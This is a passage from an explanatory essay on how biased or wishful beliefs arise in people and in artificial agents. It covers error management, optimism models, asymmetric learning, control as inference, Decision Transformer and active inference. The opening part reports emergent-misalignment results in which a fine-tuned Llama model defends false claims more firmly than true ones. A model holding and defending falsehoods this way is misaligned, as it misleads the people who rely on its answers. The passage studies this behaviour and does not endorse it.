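| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play had a shallow effect on the fine-tuned models. They identified themselves as their characters 98.4% of the time but usually gave up the characters' false beliefs under mild pressure, often while staying in character. When challenged on true claims that the persona would also have accepted, they held firm 64.9% of the time, so they weren't simply giving in to any pushback. Open Character Training had a larger effect and also made Llama deny modern facts more often.

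The comparison with emergent misalignment is less direct than it appears in the table, because the figure of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the two behavioural figures cover 13 categories of claim. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Statements with higher probe scores were more likely to be defended, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

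Perc (2025) would reject the question, arguing in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models complete patterns of text and form no beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "belief" as shorthand for what the probes and behavioural tests measure. Those measurements are enough to show that two models can make the same false statement but differ in how much it affects their other answers.

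The challenge test measures how firmly a model holds a belief, which isn't enough to show that the belief is justified. A model with good evidence might reasonably become less sure when told that many experts disagree. The misaligned version of Llama defended false claims 56% of the time but true ones only 35% of the time, so its firmness was a poor guide to the truth. To find out what a model bases a claim on, a designer would have to vary the evidence and see whether the claim changed with it, or store the reasons outside the model in a system like Doyle's.

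## Whether a biased belief can serve an agent better than an accurate one

A belief can be unjustified and still be useful. An inspector that thinks every cracked building is about to fall will be wrong about most of them, but it won't leave people inside the ones that do fall. Designers who cared only about saving lives might prefer it to a more accurate inspector. Biologists, psychologists and economists have suggested several ways a biased belief could help an agent. Some mistakes do far more harm than others, people enjoy hopeful expectations, and agents that learn more from good news than from bad news sometimes get more reward.

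### When one mistake costs more than another

Engineers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast, because missing a real fire would be much worse. According to error management theory, natural selection has done something similar to human judgment. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that if one mistake was consistently more harmful than its opposite over evolutionary history, people should have evolved a bias towards the less harmful one. This would make them paranoid about outside threats but optimistic about their own efforts. For example, people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers.

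How sure does the inspector have to be before it evacuates a building? Let p be its credence that the building is unsafe, M the cost of a miss (leaving people in an unsafe building) and F the cost of a false alarm (evacuating a safe one). The inspector should evacuate when the expected cost of leaving people inside is greater than that of evacuating:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

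If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for evacuating is 1/11, or about 0.09. Based on the cracks alone, the inspector's credence is 0.31, so it should evacuate the building even if it feels no fear.

Now suppose fear raises the inspector's credence to 0.6. It still evacuates the building, so the fear hasn't improved that decision. But the city also uses the inspector's belief to decide whether to demolish the building. If demolishing a sound building is as bad as leaving an unsound one standing, the threshold for demolition is 0.5.

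| Decision | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold | Credence of 0.31 | Credence of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 10 | 0.09 | evacuate | evacuate |
| Demolish | 1 | 0.50 | leave standing | demolish |

The frightened inspector demolishes the building, although 69 of 100 buildings with the same evidence are sound. The inspector's fear suited one decision, but the fear also changed a belief that the city uses for both decisions.

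### Biased beliefs and biased behaviour

McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that error management theorists often fail to distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. Behaviour is biased if an agent makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. This can happen even when the agent's beliefs are unbiased, which here means that they do not depart systematically from what Bayes' rule would give.

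*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) uses a gamble to show the difference between a distorted belief and a mistaken choice. A player has a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Anyone who can spare the dollar should accept, and will nearly always lose it. The player knows the odds exactly, but someone who saw only the results might think the player was wildly optimistic.

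Haselton and Nettle define the adoption of a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true," which invites confusion between believing something and acting as if it were true. In one of their examples, an animal sees something that could be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and the animal loses 1 unit if it retreats from a stick. If it loses 10 units by overlooking a snake, then under their formula it should retreat even when a stick is slightly more likely than a snake to produce what it sees (a likelihood ratio of 0.82). If it loses 50 units, it should retreat even when a stick is over five times as likely to produce what it sees.

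The animal's belief can be perfectly accurate even though its retreat looks like a strong bias towards seeing snakes. With a likelihood ratio of 0.82, Bayes' rule gives it a credence of only 0.08 that the object is a snake. It retreats because even that small a chance is too risky.

McKay and Efferson show that an agent could become more cautious by raising its credence that the danger is present, by raising its estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, or by becoming more confident that the two errors differ in severity at all. Many combinations of these changes would produce the same behaviour, so caution alone isn't evidence of a biased belief. They also show that the threshold for caution falls fastest when the two errors first become unequal. The threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.33 when a miss becomes twice as bad as a false alarm, but only from 0.09 to 0.05 when it goes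 from 10 to 20 times as bad. An accurate agent can therefore look biased even when a miss is only modestly worse than a false alarm.

Some of the evidence does seem to concern beliefs. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, John Neuhoff found that people judged sounds that grew louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that grew fainter. Haselton and Nettle explain this by pointing out that it is better to be ready for an approaching object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early. Someone who knows that a lorry will arrive in four seconds can jump out of the way after one second, and can also use the same estimate to judge whether a child further down the road has time to move.

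Even careful experiments can fail to show whether people hold a biased belief or only act as if they do. Wilke and Barrett had people predict whether the next place they searched for fruit would have any, and paid them equally for every correct answer. People expected streaks although the sequence was random, so the cost of mistakes couldn't explain their guesses. But every way of guessing a random sequence does equally well, so people could guess streaks without losing money and may not have believed in them. McKay and Efferson suggest using sequences in which hits and misses tend to alternate. If people kept predicting streaks even though it lost them money, that would be much better evidence of a false belief.

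### Emotion as a way to adjust the bias

The best level of caution depends on the circumstances, since missing a threat is more dangerous to an animal that is sick or alone. Haselton and Nettle suggest that emotions may adjust an animal's biases to suit its situation. They describe an experiment in which Jon Maner and colleagues showed people frightening or romantic film clips, then asked them to interpret photographs of neutral faces. The researchers told them that the people in the photographs were hiding an emotion. After the frightening clip, the mostly White participants saw more anger in men's faces, especially those of Black and Arab men. After the romantic clip, men saw more sexual arousal in women's faces, particularly attractive ones.

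The effects were specific to the emotion, as the theory predicts. Fear made participants see more anger in the faces but not more arousal, so the clips hadn't made them see more emotion of every kind. Participants were also judging what the faces expressed, not deciding what to do, so the result is better evidence of biased belief than a frightened person's decision to cross the street would be.

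It also shows what can go wrong. The fear was incidental, because it came from a film. And natural selection shapes a bias according to how mistakes affect the reproductive success of the person who has it. If a frightened person wrongly takes a stranger for an attacker, the stranger may suffer most, but that suffering doesn't affect selection unless it rebounds on the frightened person. Haselton and Nettle say that the mind is designed for fitness, not truth. A city that copied such a bias into its inspector would also copy priorities it had not chosen.

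### An agent that cannot adjust its thresholds

If accurate beliefs with well-chosen thresholds always do at least as well as biased beliefs, it is hard to see why natural selection would ever favour the biased ones. McKay and Efferson answer that something, such as the resources required for the neural machinery, must have prevented people from having accurate beliefs. Haselton and Nettle don't mention this assumption in their article, but the theory depends on it.

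Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest several possibilities for the missing constraint. An animal may be unable to track how often its mistakes happen and how much harm they do, or the calculation may take too much time or energy. Adjusting existing machinery may also have been an easier evolutionary step than building something new. A better design may also be unable to evolve if every path to it passes through versions that survive less well. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, likewise accept that biased beliefs can be optimal, although biased outcomes are not, and want theorists to study the constraints that real decision-making mechanisms impose.

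Suppose the inspector has such a constraint and acts only on claims it considers more likely than not, so all its thresholds are fixed at 0.5. If evacuation is its only decision, a biased belief solves the problem completely. Multiplying the odds of danger by ten raises a credence of 0.09 to 0.5, so the inspector evacuates exactly the buildings that an accurate inspector with a threshold of 0.09 would evacuate.

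The solution fails when the same belief has a second use. Suppose 100 buildings each have a 0.31 probability of being unsafe, and 31 are. A needless evacuation counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a missed one as a loss of 10. Demolishing a safe building or leaving an unsafe one standing counts as a loss of D units.

| Inspector | Cost of evacuation mistakes | Cost of demolition mistakes |
|---|---|---|
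| Credence of 0.31, both thresholds stuck at 0.5 | 31 × 10 = 310 | 31 × D |
| Credence raised to 0.6, both thresholds stuck at 0.5 | 69 × 1 = 69 | 69 × D |
| Credence of 0.31, thresholds of 0.09 and 0.5 | 69 × 1 = 69 | 31 × D |

For the inspector with stuck thresholds, the bias reduces the cost of evacuations by 241 units but raises the cost of demolitions by 38 × D, so it lowers the total only if D is less than about 6.3. Demolishing a sound building surely costs more than six needless evacuations, so even this inspector would do better with accurate beliefs. The inspector with separate thresholds does at least as well as the other two whatever D is.

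Johnson and colleagues are therefore most persuasive about simple systems whose signals serve one purpose, such as a reflex or an allergy. People use their beliefs for many purposes, including explaining things to others, so biased beliefs do them more harm. That doesn't rule out such beliefs in people, since evolution may have had nothing better available.

Efferson and colleagues tested how much such biases affect behaviour. In their model, agents receive private signals about the world and watch one another's choices, and a bias makes them mistake some reassuring signals for alarming ones. Unless the bias was strong, the agents' beliefs often still moved towards the truth as information came in. In an accompanying experiment, people made minor mistakes more often when this helped them avoid serious ones. The researchers also tried to activate a bias called hyperactive agency detection,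 a readiness to see someone's intentions behind ambiguous events, but this had no detectable effect on people's choices. This suggests that the consequences people currently face explain much of the behaviour that theorists have attributed to those their ancestors faced, though one failed attempt doesn't show that the bias doesn't exist.

According to *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals in large groups should avoid starting out with a strong bias, even when one mistake is much worse than the other. A strongly biased individual may raise the alarm on almost no evidence, others may take this as a sign of danger, and the false alarm then spreads. For example, if ten inspectors share reports and each inflates its belief that a building is dangerous as a precaution, each will mistake the others' caution for evidence about the building.

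### The pleasure of an optimistic belief

Economists have a different argument for biased belief, which applies even to an agent that handles probabilities and thresholds correctly. People enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who expects an investment to succeed is happier while waiting, whether or not it succeeds. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) ask which beliefs would make such a person happiest on average over their life, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the results of their decisions.

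The person in the model chooses the best action according to their beliefs, so false beliefs lead to worse decisions. The person can misjudge how likely an event is but can't believe that an impossible event might happen. A lottery player can be sure that she will win, but only if she has bought a ticket. The model assigns these beliefs to the person, who doesn't know that they are biased.

Brunnermeier and Parker's main result is that a little optimism almost always helps. When the bias is small, the gain from pleasant anticipation grows in proportion to the bias, while the loss from worse decisions grows in proportion to its square. The loss starts slowly because the person begins from the best possible decision, and a small change to the best investment, for example, hardly changes its expected return.

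For instance, let the bias be b, the pleasure it adds 10 × b, and the loss from worse decisions 50 × b².

| Bias in the person's credence | Added pleasure | Loss from worse decisions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 4.50 | −1.50 |

The best bias here is 0.10. At a bias of 0.01, the pleasure is 20 times the loss, but at 0.20 the two are equal. The argument requires a decision that the person can adjust gradually, such as how much to invest. When the choice is between evacuating and staying, a small bias usually does no harm because it doesn't change the decision, but one just large enough to cross the threshold can reverse it.

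Brunnermeier and Parker's model explains why people buy lottery tickets even though they lose money on average. The ticket costs little, and a tiny chance of a fortune lets them hope for a lot. The model also predicts that people can disagree even when they have the same information. In one example, an asset has a 0.75 probability of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of investors believe the probability is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against it. The two groups are equally happy.

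Brunnermeier and Parker expect beliefs to be more accurate when mistakes do more harm. They suggest that people start out optimistic and think harder when the stakes are high, and they cite evidence that weather forecasters and professional odds-makers predict very accurately. But the bias that serves an agent best can be large. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* considers an agent that can work towards a target or hope that luck will get it there. With unconstrained beliefs, the agent becomes certain that luck alone will be enough. It makes no effort, enjoys the prospect of complete success, and on average gets much less than it expected.

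### What a taste for hope does to choices

*On Two Points of View Regarding Revealed Preference and Behavioral Economics*, by the economist Ran Spiegler, examines models in which people get utility from their beliefs. Suppose an investor can buy a flat in a building that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. She gains 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it isn't, for an average result of −5. If she becomes certain that the building is sound, she also gets utility of 10 from looking forward to the gain. Her total is then 10 − 5 = 5, which is better than the 0 she would get by staying out, so she adopts the belief and buys the flat. Spiegler objects that in these models, an option the person never takes can reverse their choice between two others.

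Now the seller offers her the whole block as well, which would gain her 30 or lose her 100. The average result is −35.

| What she buys | Her credence that the building is sound | Anticipated result | Average actual result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block | 1 | 30 | −35 | −5 |
| The flat | 0.8 | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she were certain that the building was sound, she would now buy the block, which is far too dangerous. She prefers the flat only if her credence is 0.8 or lower, and then she can't enjoy the prospect enough to make up for the loss. Her best option is to believe the truth and buy nothing. She turns down the flat because the block is also on offer, although she never wanted the block.

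This may still be true of people, since temptation can make it sensible to stay sober. But it makes the theory harder to test, because an economist can't work out what the investor wants just from her choices between pairs of options. Spiegler and Kfir Eliaz, among others, identified a related difficulty with how such people choose information, and Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge it.

*Priors and Desires* describes further oddities in a model where what people stand to gain affects what they believe. An optimist who decides to have a picnic becomes more confident of good weather, which makes the picnic look even better. A pessimist who makes the same decision becomes more worried about rain and wants to cancel. The pessimist may have no stable choice, because each plan looks worse as soon as they adopt it. If the picnic also depends on a child recovering from an illness, news about the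 child's health can change a parent's weather forecast, even though it is irrelevant to the weather.

In the model, people distort their beliefs to feel better. Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this assumption in five experiments with 1,714 people, reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). Participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They earned more by answering correctly, and their answers couldn't prevent the shock. They were still worse at identifying the threatening patterns, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Paying participants more for accuracy reduced the bias only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.

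When the patterns signalled possible gains instead, the bias disappeared. This supports the idea that people distort beliefs to relieve anxiety, but it is harder to reconcile with Brunnermeier and Parker's argument, which applies equally to looking forward to a prize. People may be less motivated by the pleasure of hope than by the wish to escape dread.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

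An agent can also acquire a biased belief gradually, by giving good news more weight than bad. Suppose the inspector keeps a running estimate, V, of the probability that a building on its street is sound. Each time it learns the truth about a building, it moves V part of the way towards 1 if the building was sound and towards 0 if it wasn't. The learning rate, which sets how far V moves, is α⁺ after good news and α⁻ after bad news.

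If a share p of the buildings is sound, the average upward movement per building is p × α⁺ × (1 − V), and the average downward movement is (1 − p) × α⁻ × V. The estimate settles around the value at which these are equal:

V = p × α⁺ / [p × α⁺ + (1 − p) × α⁻]

With a true rate of 0.5 and learning rates of 0.2 and 0.1, V settles around 0.67 (0.10 / 0.15). Inspecting another thousand buildings won't correct the error, because the inspector will misweight those results too. With equal learning rates, V would settle around 0.5.

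Tali Sharot and colleagues reported this kind of asymmetry in people in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). Participants estimated their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, the researchers told them how common the event was among people like them. When participants later estimated their chances again, they changed their estimates more if the news had been better than they expected than if it had been worse.

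Fear seems to remove the asymmetry. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Neil Garrett, Sharot and colleagues found that people under threat took in bad news more readily, both in the laboratory and among firefighters on duty. This appears to conflict with Engelmann's result, in which anxiety led people to avoid the unwelcome answer. The results may differ because Engelmann's participants feared the thing they were judging, so denial could relieve their anxiety. Garrett's laboratory participants were dreading a speech, and misjudging their risk of burglary couldn't make them feel better about it.

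### The statistical objection

Punit Shah and colleagues argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that these studies' method can produce the asymmetry even if people are perfectly rational, because the researchers provide the average risk while the participants estimate their own.

Suppose a woman thinks 40% of people will get a disease. She has never smoked, which halves her odds, so she puts her own risk at 25%. Researchers then tell her the average is 30%, and they count this as bad news because it is higher than 25%. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate to about 18%. When she does, she appears to have ignored bad news and become more optimistic for no reason. A study may count many such cases if many participants have good reason to think they are safer than average.

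Shah and colleagues compared people's estimates with those given by Bayes' rule and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the effect survived several tests designed to address the criticism. But in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Jason Burton and colleagues used the same method with neutral events, which people had no reason to hope for or fear. They still found asymmetric updating, and the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. This is strong evidence against treating the original task as a measure of optimism. It doesn't show that people learn equally from good and bad news. Other experiments measure learning more directly by having people choose repeatedly between options and see what they win.

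### Why the asymmetry can raise reward

In simulations, agents that learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes sometimes earn more than agents that learn from both at the same rate. Romain Cazé and Matthijs van der Meer explained one reason in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes* (2013). An agent choosing between two options needs to know only which is better, not exactly how good each is. If its choices are somewhat random, it will choose the better option more often when its estimates of the two are further apart, and unequal learning rates can widen that gap.

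When the rate for good news is twice the rate for bad news, the estimates settle around the following values.

| True chances of reward | Settled estimates | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.18 and 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Optimistic learning therefore helps when rewards are rare, because it widens the gap, but does harm when they are common. In that case, the agent would do better to learn more from bad news. So the simulations support tuning the learning rates to the environment rather than using optimistic ones everywhere.

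Germain Lefebvre and colleagues found a more general advantage for a related bias in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their simulated agents gave extra weight to signs that they had chosen well, learning more from good results for the option they had chosen and from bad results for the option they had rejected. This tended to make them overvalue the better option and undervalue the worse one, so they earned more than unbiased learners across a wide range of settings. The benefit was greatest when their choices were noisy.

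*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert et al., 2024) reports the same pattern in language models. On learning tasks from psychology, the models learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse. The effect reversed for options they hadn't chosen, and it disappeared when the task didn't present the model as the one making the choice. The researchers also trained simple networks to earn as much reward as possible across many such tasks, and these developed similar asymmetries. Nobody had given the networks feelings to protect, so the pattern can arise simply because it earns more reward, and it doesn't prove that a person or a model is hopeful.

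As with the frightened inspector, though, the benefit depends on how the agent uses the belief. The distorted estimates help an agent choose between two options, but they would mislead it if it had to decide how much to pay for one of them or tell someone else how often that option succeeds.

### Building an agent without these constraints

The harm from errors matters as much for a machine as for a person, but a designer can usually account for it by setting a separate threshold for each decision, which takes almost no extra time or memory. This removes most of the constraints that Johnson and colleagues describe. Some remain when a designer must use parts that others built. If a city's evacuation system responds only to reports of at least 0.5, an engineer who can't change the system might send it an inflated number. The engineer should give that number a different name, such as "alarm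 level", and still report the inspector's credence of 0.31 to everyone else.

The argument from pleasure applies to an agent only if it enjoys its expectations. Brunnermeier and Parker show that accurate beliefs are optimal if well-being excludes the pleasures of anticipation and memory. In their model, anticipation is the only reason to distort a belief, and any effect of the distortion on behaviour is harmful. There is no good evidence that a building inspection program enjoys expecting buildings to be sound. If a future system did, its pleasure might matter, but the people in the buildings would suffer from its mistakes. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the same person enjoys the hope and suffers the consequences.

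Uneven learning has the strongest case for use in artificial agents, since it has raised reward in simulations that involve no feelings. But if it helps by compensating for noisy choices, a designer may be able to reduce the noise instead. If the agent needs exaggerated estimates to choose well, it can use them for that purpose and keep a separate count of its successes and failures. An inspector that has found 500 of 1,000 buildings sound can then report a rate of 0.5, even if it uses an estimate of 0.67 to make its next choice.

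## How planning and reward can produce wishful beliefs in artificial agents

An artificial agent can believe what it would like to be true even if it has nothing like hope or fear. Some agents plan by assuming they will succeed, some store their goals as predictions, and some earn reward for whatever their sensors show. In all these designs, the agent's goals can distort its beliefs about the world or cut it off from accurate information about it.

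### Planning by assuming success

A planner normally predicts what will happen if it takes an action. Some programs instead assume that the agent succeeded and infer which actions it probably took. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this approach, known as control as inference. It appeals to computer scientists because it lets them treat a plan as an unknown, and they already have powerful tools for inferring unknowns from probabilities.

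1. The program starts from a model of the world, which gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another.
2. For each moment, it adds a variable that is either "success" or "failure". The probability of success is e^r, where r is the reward at that moment. Rewards are zero or negative, so this is never more than 1.
3. It assumes success at every moment and uses Bayes' rule to infer the actions.

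Planning by assuming success works well in a world without chance, where each plan has a single outcome and the plan with the highest reward comes out as the most probable. When chance plays a part, assuming success also makes lucky events look more probable than they are.

Suppose the inspector can take a shortcut through a courtyard. This is a gamble that it wins 10% of the time, because the gate is open one day in ten. If the gate is open, the probability of success is 0.9, and if it is locked, the probability is 0.1. Assuming success gives

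P(open | success) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

The inspector's belief that the gate is open has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. This is the correct probability given that the shortcut succeeds, since the gate was open on half of the days when it succeeded. But it is the wrong probability for deciding whether to take the shortcut today, because the program has treated the success the inspector wants as already observed.

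The error grows with the stakes. The formula in step 2 gives an open gate a reward of −0.11 and a locked one a reward of −2.30, so the shortcut averages −2.08. Suppose the long way round always has a reward of −1.90, which is better. Programs of this kind pick each option with a probability that rises with its value, so they sometimes choose the worse one. The table shows what happens when every reward is multiplied by five.

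| | Original rewards | Rewards five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the gate is open, assuming success | 0.50 | 0.9998 |
| Chance of taking the shortcut, assuming success | 55% | 99.9% |
| Chance of taking the shortcut with the true odds | 45% | 29% |

In the first row, higher stakes alone make the inspector almost certain that the gate is open, though nothing about the gate has changed.

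Levine explains that the program plans as if the agent had some control over chance, with a penalty for using it. An agent with that control would sensibly remove the worst outcomes of its risky actions. Real agents don't have this control, and Levine warns that the resulting plans can be disastrous.

The repair is to hold the world-model fixed and let only the policy vary, a policy being the agent's rule for choosing actions. The two ways of valuing an action differ in one term:

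assuming success: value = reward + log E[e^V]

with the world-model fixed: value = reward + E[V]

V is the value of the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. In the first formula, one very good outcome can outweigh many likely bad ones. The second gives each outcome its proper weight, which produces the last row of the table. Levine shows that using the second formula is also a form of approximate inference, so a designer can keep most of the same tools.

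Both the fault and the repair can be derived mathematically, without any experiment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes the optimism as an artefact of exact inference. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) goes further and criticises the success variable itself as an arbitrary choice that spread because it was convenient. It proposes instead inferring how likely the best policy is to pass through each state and action.

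### Agents that copy lucky successes

The same fault has appeared in trained agents. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied programs such as Decision Transformer, which learn from records of past episodes to predict what the agent did, given the situation and the total reward that followed. An engineer then asks for a high reward, and the agent does whatever the program predicts.

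In their simplest test, an agent has three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. The records contain each action equally often, so among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. An agent that asks for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

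−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17

More data wouldn't help, because asking for a reward of 1 leaves out every episode in which the same gamble lost. Similarly, an inspector that asked for days when the street was finished early and nobody got hurt would partly copy inspectors who had skipped the beams and been lucky.

Paster and colleagues repaired the method with a program called ESPER, which works in three stages. It first sorts the episodes into groups, chosen so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict how chance events turn out. In the gambling task, a group might contain every episode with the same action, whether the agent won or lost. ESPER then calculates each group's average reward, and finally trains the agent to act on a request for a given average reward. The table shows each method's best results over three training runs, on a scale where the highest possible average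 is 1. CQL is a more conventional method that learns the value of actions.

| Task | Asks for a reward | Asks for an average reward (ESPER) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Relying on luck ruined the agent's performance at gambling but did less harm in Connect Four, where the agent still beat CQL. The fault was easy to miss because researchers had mostly tested such agents on tasks with little or no randomness.

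Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data and a perfect learner, such an agent can reliably reach a goal it asks for if and only if assuming the goal leaves the predicted effects of its actions unchanged. The goal "finish the street early" does not meet this condition if finishing early depends on an open gate.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) instead attributes the problem to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the designer cares about. In the gambling task, a reward of 1 counts as success however much the same action loses on other occasions. If the designer cared only about how often the agent got 1, copying successes would be an improvement, since it raises the share of safe choices from a third to two-thirds. When the definition of success matches the designer's goal, the danger is that the policy changes too little. This makes the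 method more defensible than the gambling result suggests, but a designer who cares about rare disasters has to include them in the definition of success.

Agents like these show biased behaviour more clearly than biased belief. Decision Transformer predicts actions and can do so without estimating the odds. A program that also learned to predict events from the successful episodes would falsely believe that the gamble reliably succeeds, because it always does in those episodes.

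### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, links goals and beliefs even more closely. An agent predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce the mismatch between prediction and reality. It can revise the prediction, as in perception, or act to make it come true. On this account, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it won't be hungry.

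*Hierarchical Active Inference* turns preferences into predictions by defining the value of an outcome as the logarithm of its prior probability. An outcome the agent expects with probability 0.9 is therefore worth 2.2 units more than one it expects with probability 0.1. Levine's success variable uses the same relation in reverse, turning rewards into probabilities. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020), assuming a desired outcome ignores whether the agent can bring it about, while active inference tries to account for both the agent's desire and its ability to fulfill it, without assuming the outcome.

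Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single prediction can't serve as both a belief and a desire. Beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires are satisfied when the world changes to fit them. A prediction can drive action only if the agent gives it more weight than the evidence against it, and giving the prediction more weight means giving that evidence less.

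Suppose the inspector reaches for a door handle 30 cm away. To get its arm moving, it predicts that its hand is already there. If it gives this prediction 90% of the weight and its senses 10%, then before it moves, it estimates that its hand has already travelled 0.9 × 30 = 27 cm. Giving the prediction less weight would make the estimate more accurate but leave the inspector with less reason to move. People don't seem to face this trade-off, since they can watch their hand as they reach and correct its path. Yon and colleagues also point out that people with addictions may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it, which is hard to explain unless wanting and expecting are separate.

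In 2026, *Active inference and speech motor control* still called the objection troubling, because speakers too have to monitor a movement while they carry it out.

### The defenders' reply

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reply in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that active inference comes in two forms. Models of movement needn't contain desires, but models of decision-making do. The mathematical terms for these desires have other names, but they represent both what the agent wants and how strongly.

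Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain the difference with an old puzzle. An agent that only wants its predictions to come true could sit in a dark room and correctly predict darkness forever. In the version they call optimistic, the agent leaves because it keeps predicting a full stomach and hunger contradicts that prediction. To keep going, it must expect a world with food in it, whether or not there is any, so wishful thinking is part of its design.

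Representing an agent's desires as predictions makes learning awkward. For the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" to drive action, the agent must not revise it after going thirsty for a few hours. But the agent must revise it on learning that the water is contaminated. An agent whose desires are separate from its predictions can stop wanting the water instead.

In the newer version, which Junker and colleagues call preference predictive processing, the agent scores each policy by how much uncertainty it would remove and how close it would come to preferred outcomes. The program keeps three separate tables:

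- Table A holds what the agent expects to observe in each state.
- Table B holds how its actions change the state.
- Table C holds the observations it prefers.

In one thought experiment, an agent prefers to see red but finds blue wherever it goes. It updates table A and comes to expect blue, while its preferences, stored in table C, still favour red. The agent therefore believes it will see blue but wants to see red, even if its programmers call both tables "beliefs" because both contain probabilities.

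This reply works only by giving up the claim that prediction alone explains the mind. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory can't both limit itself to one kind of mental state and give a complete account of action. Its supporters still disagree about which to choose. *Active Inference* (2026) presents the separation of belief from preference as a strength, because it lets an engineer trace odd behaviour to a mistaken belief or an unusual preference. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the separation is unnecessary and builds desire out of inferences about the agent's affect and its confidence in its policies.

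If table C has no influence on how the agent updates tables A and B, the agent's preferences can't make it expect sound buildings. If a single prediction that resists revision serves as both preference and belief, an inspector that "expects" sound beams will discount a crack it observes. The red and blue agent is a thought experiment, and Smith and colleagues supported their reply with simple simulations of an agent leaving a dark room. Both show that engineers can keep preferences and beliefs separate within active inference, but not that brains do so.

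### Affect as confidence in a model

Active inference also offers one of the more careful proposals for what affect might do in an artificial agent. *Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) treats valence as the agent's estimate of how well its model for choosing actions is working. The paper calls a change in this estimate affective charge, which is positive when events raise the estimate and negative when they lower it. The agent keeps a running belief about its valence and uses it to decide in advance how confidently to act.

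Suppose the inspector has two plans, one scoring a point higher than the other, and chooses each with a probability proportional to e^(γ × score), where γ is its confidence in its model. With a γ of 2, it picks the better-scoring plan 88% of the time. After a run of failures lowers γ to 0.5, it picks that plan only 62% of the time. Its credence that the building is unsafe can stay at 0.31 throughout.

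Affect here changes the agent's belief about its own beliefs. This is a reasonable role for affect, since repeated failure is evidence that a model is poor. Hesp and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that learned the layout of a T-shaped maze and then had to cope when the layout reversed. They describe this as a first step, to be followed by a comparison with people's behaviour and brain activity.

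In an earlier model, affect directly changes how fast the agent updates its beliefs. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) defines valence by whether the mismatch between expectation and sensation is shrinking or growing. When it grows, valence is negative and the agent learns faster. The learning rate therefore depends on whether the agent's predictions are failing, whereas in the optimistic learning found in some studies of people, it depends on whether the news is welcome. In this model, an unexpectedly sound building can speed up learning as much as an unexpectedly dangerous one.

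The benefit depends on keeping preferences out of the predictions. If the inspector treats its preference for sound buildings as a prediction that they will be sound, every unsafe building counts as a failed prediction, even when cracks made the danger obvious. The inspector would then no longer be able to tell from its negative valence whether its model is inaccurate or the buildings are unsafe.

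### The delusion box

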